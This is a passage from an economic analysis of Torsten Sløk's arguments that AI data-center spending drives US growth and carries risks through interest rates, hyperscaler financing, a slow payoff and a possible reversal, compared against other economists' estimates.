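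| Soto and colleagues | Q1 2026 | Software, computers, data-center and power construction | Both | 1.18 points gross, 0.73 net, of 2.1% |
| Knightley | Year to Q2 2026 | Computers, software | Both | 44% of growth gross, 36% net |
| Econbrowser | Q3 2026 | Computers, software | Net | About zero |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from definitions. Furman and the Bank of Italy economists count the same categories, but only the latter subtract imports. His estimate also covers a half-year of weak growth, while theirs includes a strong third quarter. S&P Global's 80% is a share of private domestic demand, which excludes trade, government and inventories, so it isn't comparable with a share of GDP growth.

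The net estimates for 2025 are harder to reconcile. They range from zero at Goldman to about 0.5 points in the Fed economists' data. The disagreement is partly about facts, namely how many of the imports went into AI investment and how much US production the official statistics miss. Economists also disagree about how much other activity AI displaced, and choosing different BEA categories can't settle that.

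Sløk's figure for 2026 is gross, meaning that imports aren't subtracted. His 2025 figures are probably gross too, though he doesn't say whether they are, and Apollo's August 2025 note doesn't mention imports. His figure of one percentage point for the first quarter of 2025 is almost the same as the Fed economists' gross estimate of 0.99 and twice their net estimate of 0.50. Data centers' contribution to growth in the first half of the year also comes close to that of consumer spending only if imports aren't subtracted.

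Sløk's 2026 figure looks high even for a gross one. It is equivalent to 1.7 points at an annual rate over three quarters. If the Fed economists' figure of 1.18 points for the first of those quarters is right, the other two would have to average about 2 points, far more than in any quarter since their series began in 2022. Sløk's figure is hard to explain unless he counts more kinds of spending than they do.

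## The risks Sløk draws from the charts

Sløk usually forecasts that AI spending will keep the US economy growing. iCapital's *Beyond 60/40 Video*, a summary of an interview about the 2026 outlook, lists the data-center buildout, cheaper oil and a weaker dollar among his reasons to expect growth that year. In *AI and Financial Stability*, a June paper for a European Central Bank forum, Sløk (2026) called a gradual and "broadly positive" transition the most likely outcome. He has been right about growth so far. The economy expanded in each of the first three quarters of 2026, and fastest in the third. But he has also used his charts to argue that the boom could do damage even before it ends.

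### Interest rates

When the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, companies usually build less because borrowing costs more. After the increases that began in 2022, office construction fell but data-center construction kept rising. Sløk's explanation for this has changed. In 2024 he credited fiscal policy. In October 2025, in Apollo's *AI Boom*, he wrote that the rising share prices of the Magnificent Seven (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) were ultimately funding data centers. By 2026, in Apollo's *Monetary Policy Transmission Mechanism Not Working for Data Centers*, his explanation was that investors and hyperscalers expected AI to earn more than the higher cost of capital.

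The charts fit all three explanations because they show only that two kinds of construction diverged. The split could have happened at any interest rate. Remote work reduced the demand for offices after the pandemic, and ChatGPT came out eight months after the first rate increase. The charts also cannot show how many more data centers companies would have built if rates had stayed low.

The share-price explanation is probably the weakest. All seven companies' shares fell sharply in 2022, yet data-center construction kept growing. According to Sløk's figures, the hyperscalers could still pay for all their capex in mid-2025 from the cash their businesses generated, without raising money from shareholders. High expected returns fit the facts better, but they also push up share prices, so the two explanations overlap.

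Krugman (2026), in *AI Versus Everything Else*, gives a different reason. Borrowing costs matter less for chips than for buildings because chips lose value faster. The annual cost of owning an asset is roughly the interest on its price plus its loss in value. If interest rates rise from 3% to 6%, the annual cost of a building that loses 3% of its value a year rises from 6% of its price to 9%, a 50% increase. For a server that loses 20% a year, the annual cost rises from 23% to 26%, a 13% increase. Data-center buildings last about as long as offices, but the servers cost more than the buildings, and companies presumably decide on both together.

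In an August note, *Why Higher Rates Are Slowing the Economy Less Than in Past Cycles*, Sløk (2026) called AI spending "largely indifferent" to higher rates and used this to support a forecast of firm growth. In November, Sløk offered a reason unrelated to AI for the weak effect of higher rates: companies and homeowners had locked in cheap loans during the pandemic.

By October he was treating the same insensitivity to interest rates as a problem. In Apollo's *AI’s Insensitivity to Interest Rates Is a Problem for the Fed*, he described "Dutch disease", in which a boom in one sector weakens others. Economists named it after the effect of natural gas on Dutch manufacturing. According to Stocktwits' *AI Boom Is Triggering ‘Dutch Disease’ In The US Economy*, Sløk argued that AI is absorbing capital, electricity and workers while high rates hurt housing and cars. If AI spending also adds to inflation,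 the Fed has to keep rates high for longer, and the sectors that depend on loans suffer most.

There is decent evidence that other investment has weakened. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) calculates that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Krugman adds that other investment instead rose during the technology boom of the 1990s, which money from abroad helped to finance.

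It is harder to say how much of the weakness AI caused. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich 2026), a Minneapolis Fed article, attributes today's high rates to the fight against inflation, which would have hurt housing even without data centers. Total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018. That could mean AI investment has filled a gap left by housing, or that it has pushed housing out.

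### Financing

In Apollo's *Capex share of operating cash flow for hyperscalers*, a chart from 27 October 2025, Sløk put capex at 60% of the five companies' operating cash flow. The data run from 2012 to June 2025. When the share is below 100%, the companies as a group can pay for their capex from the cash their businesses generate. Above 100%, free cash flow is negative and they have to use savings, borrow or issue shares.

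Epoch AI makes the same comparison from the five companies' filings. From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, operating cash flow grew by about 23% a year and capex by about 70%. Capex as a share of operating cash flow therefore grew by about 38% a year (1.70 ÷ 1.23). At that rate, Sløk's 60% in mid-2025 would reach 100% around the beginning of 2027. Epoch AI's own trend lines cross around the third quarter of 2026, though changing the starting point or adjusting for seasonality moves that date by about a quarter.

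The companies behind the total differ widely. On Epoch AI's trends, Oracle's capex already exceeds its operating cash flow, while Microsoft's would not do so until around the third quarter of 2028. Alphabet's capex was projected to exceed its operating cash flow in early 2027 but did so sooner, at least for one quarter. DoubleLine, an investment firm, reports that Alphabet's July 2026 results showed about $39 billion of operating cash flow and $45 billion of capex.

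Two other estimates broadly support the trend but differ on its timing. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports a projection by Arete Research, a London firm. *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, dates the crossing to the third quarter of 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the 60% figure for the previous quarter, so the post may use different companies or a different measure of earnings.

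A company can be profitable with negative free cash flow because it pays for a server up front but spreads the cost over several years when it calculates its profit. Epoch AI notes that all five companies are profitable, and increasingly so.

Whether they can support much more debt depends on future cash flow. On 28 July, Apollo (2026) published charts showing that over the previous month analysts had raised their forecasts of operating cash flow for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but had raised their capex forecasts even more, so expected free cash flow fell. In September, Sløk wrote in Apollo's *Hyperscaler Credit Rests on One Consensus Assumption* that the case for lending to hyperscalers rests on operating cash flow rising from $600 billion to $2 trillion. Over five years, that would take growth of about 27% a year, somewhat faster than the 23% Epoch AI measured.

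Sløk also expects the borrowing to affect everyone else. In his June paper, he argues that hyperscalers are selling more bonds than the usual buyers can absorb, which pushes up yields on bonds that mature in two to seven years. AI companies had issued $140 billion of investment-grade bonds so far that year, nearly as much as all other companies ($146 billion). He attributes higher short-term rates mainly to inflation, and higher rates on 20- and 30-year bonds to government deficits. Goldman's Jan Hatzius also partly blames AI borrowing for the rise of about one percentage point in developed economies' long-term rates since early 2026. He estimates that this rise will reduce GDP by a cumulative 0.6% if it lasts, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*. Neither economist separates the effect of AI bonds from that of the deficits.

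More borrowing would also make AI spending more sensitive to interest rates. In Econbrowser's *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates*, Menzie Chinn explains that a company's own cash is a relatively cheap source of funding whose cost depends less on market rates, while bonds become more expensive to issue when yields rise. Companies could pay for data centers themselves when rates rose in 2022, but they increasingly can't, so a rate increase now would affect them more.

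Sløk finds it reassuring that much of the money comes from pension funds and insurers, which, unlike bank depositors, can't demand it back overnight. He therefore expects any bust to be slower and more orderly than earlier technology busts. This is plausible, though it is also an argument for the kind of lending Apollo does. Long-term lenders can still refuse to finance new data centers, and growth depends on new spending.

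### A slow payoff

In a note published on 9 July 2026, Sløk asked what would happen if AI paid off later than analysts expected (Apollo, 2026). The consensus was that hyperscalers' free cash flow would more than double over the coming years. Sløk thought this might be too optimistic because Chinese models were gaining users and the price of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, kept falling.

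He described three consequences. Free cash flow would come late, but depreciation and committed capex would stay on schedule, which would squeeze profit margins. The Magnificent Seven's share prices would fall and, because these companies make up so much of the stock market, pull down the S&P 500. Hyperscalers would also borrow more and face a growing risk of credit downgrades. He wrote that together these could tip the economy into recession.

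Three months later he argued that the payoff really was slow. *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case* (Ma 2026) summarizes three of his notes from one week in October. Growth in token spending had slowed. Venture capital had backed 80% of the top 1% of AI spenders, so investors' money was paying many of the bills. Profit margins and revenue per worker were rising at the Magnificent Seven but not in the rest of the S&P 500. In Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, Sløk called this "zero financial payoff" outside tech.

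The last of these claims is too strong for the evidence. Averages across nearly 500 companies could be flat even if there were gains, because the gains might be too small to see or offset by something else, such as higher interest costs. Slow progress would also be normal. Alisdair McKay of the Minneapolis Fed told Horwich that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. But this doesn't help the hyperscalers much, since analysts expect their cash flow within a few years.

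Sløk's views on demand are hard to reconcile. In June he wrote that demand for AI computing was unlikely to hit a "structural ceiling". In October, in Apollo's *Slowing Token Spend Shows Compute Demand Isn’t Unlimited*, he suggested that this demand might exist only when computing is effectively free. He also described demand as highly sensitive to price. If so, falling token prices should increase total spending on tokens, because customers would buy enough extra to outweigh the lower price. Hyperscalers could still lose money on each sale, but lower prices alone would not reduce their revenue. In his July note, Sløk seems to assume that they would.

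A fall in share prices would reach the wider economy mainly through consumers, who spend more when their shares rise. Lichtenberg reports Goldman's estimate that this effect of AI stocks added 0.4 percentage points to consumer spending growth over the past year, or 0.25% of GDP. Furman estimates, using the Fed's large economic model, that by the third quarter of 2026 the buildout alone had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% when combined with the share gains. If both reversed, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the next, "nothing resembling a recession".

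Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, whose research is a source for Apollo's comparison of AI with the railroads, thinks the economy depends much more on data centers. "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers," he told Columbia Business School. The school's article also credits AI infrastructure with nearly all US growth by late 2025, a claim that is much easier to support if imports aren't subtracted. Furman's estimate is more convincing on this point because his model includes imports, the Fed's response and other investment. But he calls it "just one model", and it treats a bust as roughly a boom in reverse, although real busts can bring defaults and panic that have no counterpart in a boom.

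A fall in AI shares in October 2026 partly tested these risks. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, lost more than 30% within the month, and the annual cost of insuring its debt against default for five years rose to 11.45% of the amount insured. The cost for Meta also reached a record, but of only 1.15%, so investors were still distinguishing between weak and strong borrowers. In mid-November Sløk cited an Atlanta Fed estimate of 3.5% growth for the fourth quarter, but it is too early to conclude that the economy escaped harm. In 2000, business investment peaked three quarters after share prices did, according to Econbrowser's *Imagine* (2026).

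Sløk's best-known warning about AI shares is a separate argument, based on a July 2025 chart of share prices relative to expected profits. He concluded that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 were more overvalued than the ten largest had been in the 1990s.

### Slowdown and reversal

Sløk (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, compares hyperscaler capex with two earlier booms that ended in recessions:

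| | Peak, % of GDP | Total rise, points of GDP | Fastest rise, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler capex | 3.1 (2027, forecast) | 2.5 (2023–2027) | 0.85 (2025–2027) |
| Housing | 6.6 (2005) | 2.2 (mid-1990s–2005) | 0.5 (2002–2005) |
| Telecom and fiber | 1.2 (2000) | 0.4 (late 1990s) | 0.15 |

The AI figure of 0.85 is based on a forecast that spending will rise from 1.4% of GDP in 2025 to 3.1% in 2027. Sløk argues that growth depends on the change in spending, so a boom that builds this fast "can unwind at a similar pace". Housing fell about twice as fast as it had risen, dropping from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0% at the end of 2008, or more than one point a year.

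Economic growth can slow even while data-center spending rises. In the October 2026 forecasts, the five companies' capex rises by about $460 billion in 2026 but by only $239 billion in 2027. Before subtracting imports and spending abroad, its contribution to growth falls from about 1.5 percentage points to 0.7, even though the companies spend over a quarter more in 2027 than in 2026. The consensus in Sløk's August note was for capex to stay near 3% of GDP from 2027 to 2029. Spending would then grow only as fast as the economy, and data centers would no longer raise the economy's growth rate.

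His December 2026 note for Apollo, *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us*, has higher figures but the same pattern. The consensus forecast for capex is now about $1 trillion in 2026 and $2 trillion in 2030, with much slower growth from 2027. If GDP grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, capex would rise from about 3% of GDP to 5%, or half a percentage point a year. So even after "peak growth", AI spending would be rising as a share of GDP as fast as housing did at its fastest. Sløk warns that slower growth leaves the buildout more exposed to higher financing costs, which is hard to reconcile with his August claim that AI spending is largely insensitive to interest rates. Hatzius also expects the boost to economic growth to peak in late 2026 or early 2027 while investment keeps rising.

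In January, Edwards (2026) reported in *The $600 billion wave of AI ‘capex’ growth boosting stocks* that forecasters were already predicting a slowdown, but spending forecasts for 2026 have since risen by hundreds of billions of dollars. AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* notes that AI companies raised their capex plans by 131% between May 2025 and May 2026.

A lower growth rate doesn't always mean a smaller contribution, either. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects capex at nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to grow by 106% in 2026 and 60% in 2027. The increase in dollars would be bigger in 2027 (about $570 billion) than in 2026 (about $490 billion) because the 60% applies to a much larger base.

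A reversal would be more serious. If capex fell from 3.1% of GDP back to 1.4% in two years, the gross loss would be 1.7 points, or about 0.85 points of growth a year. In an economy that normally grows by about 2% a year, that would remove more than 40% of growth.

Sløk's note leaves out imports, which would reduce the loss because much of the lost production would be abroad. If 70% of hyperscaler capex is in the United States, the loss of 0.85 points a year shrinks to about 0.6. Furman assumes that 75% of data-center investment is imported, which would reduce that to a direct loss of about 0.15 points. With the smaller import offset in the Fed economists' figures for 2025, the direct loss would be nearly 0.4 points.

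This is the main weakness in the comparison with housing. American workers build American houses, largely from American materials, so almost all of the fall in construction after 2006 was lost domestic production. The housing bust also damaged the banks, but Sløk attributes the severity of the recession that followed to the fall in construction alone.

His "Dutch disease" argument suggests that other sectors could also soften an AI bust. If AI is taking capital, power and workers from housing and other sectors, a bust would release them, and lower interest rates would help those sectors recover. But the Fed may not be able to cut rates quickly. In November Sløk warned that inflation was moving toward 6%, and he had already raised the possibility of stagflation, a weak economy with high inflation, in Apollo's *Could an AI Reset Expose a Stagflationary Economy?*
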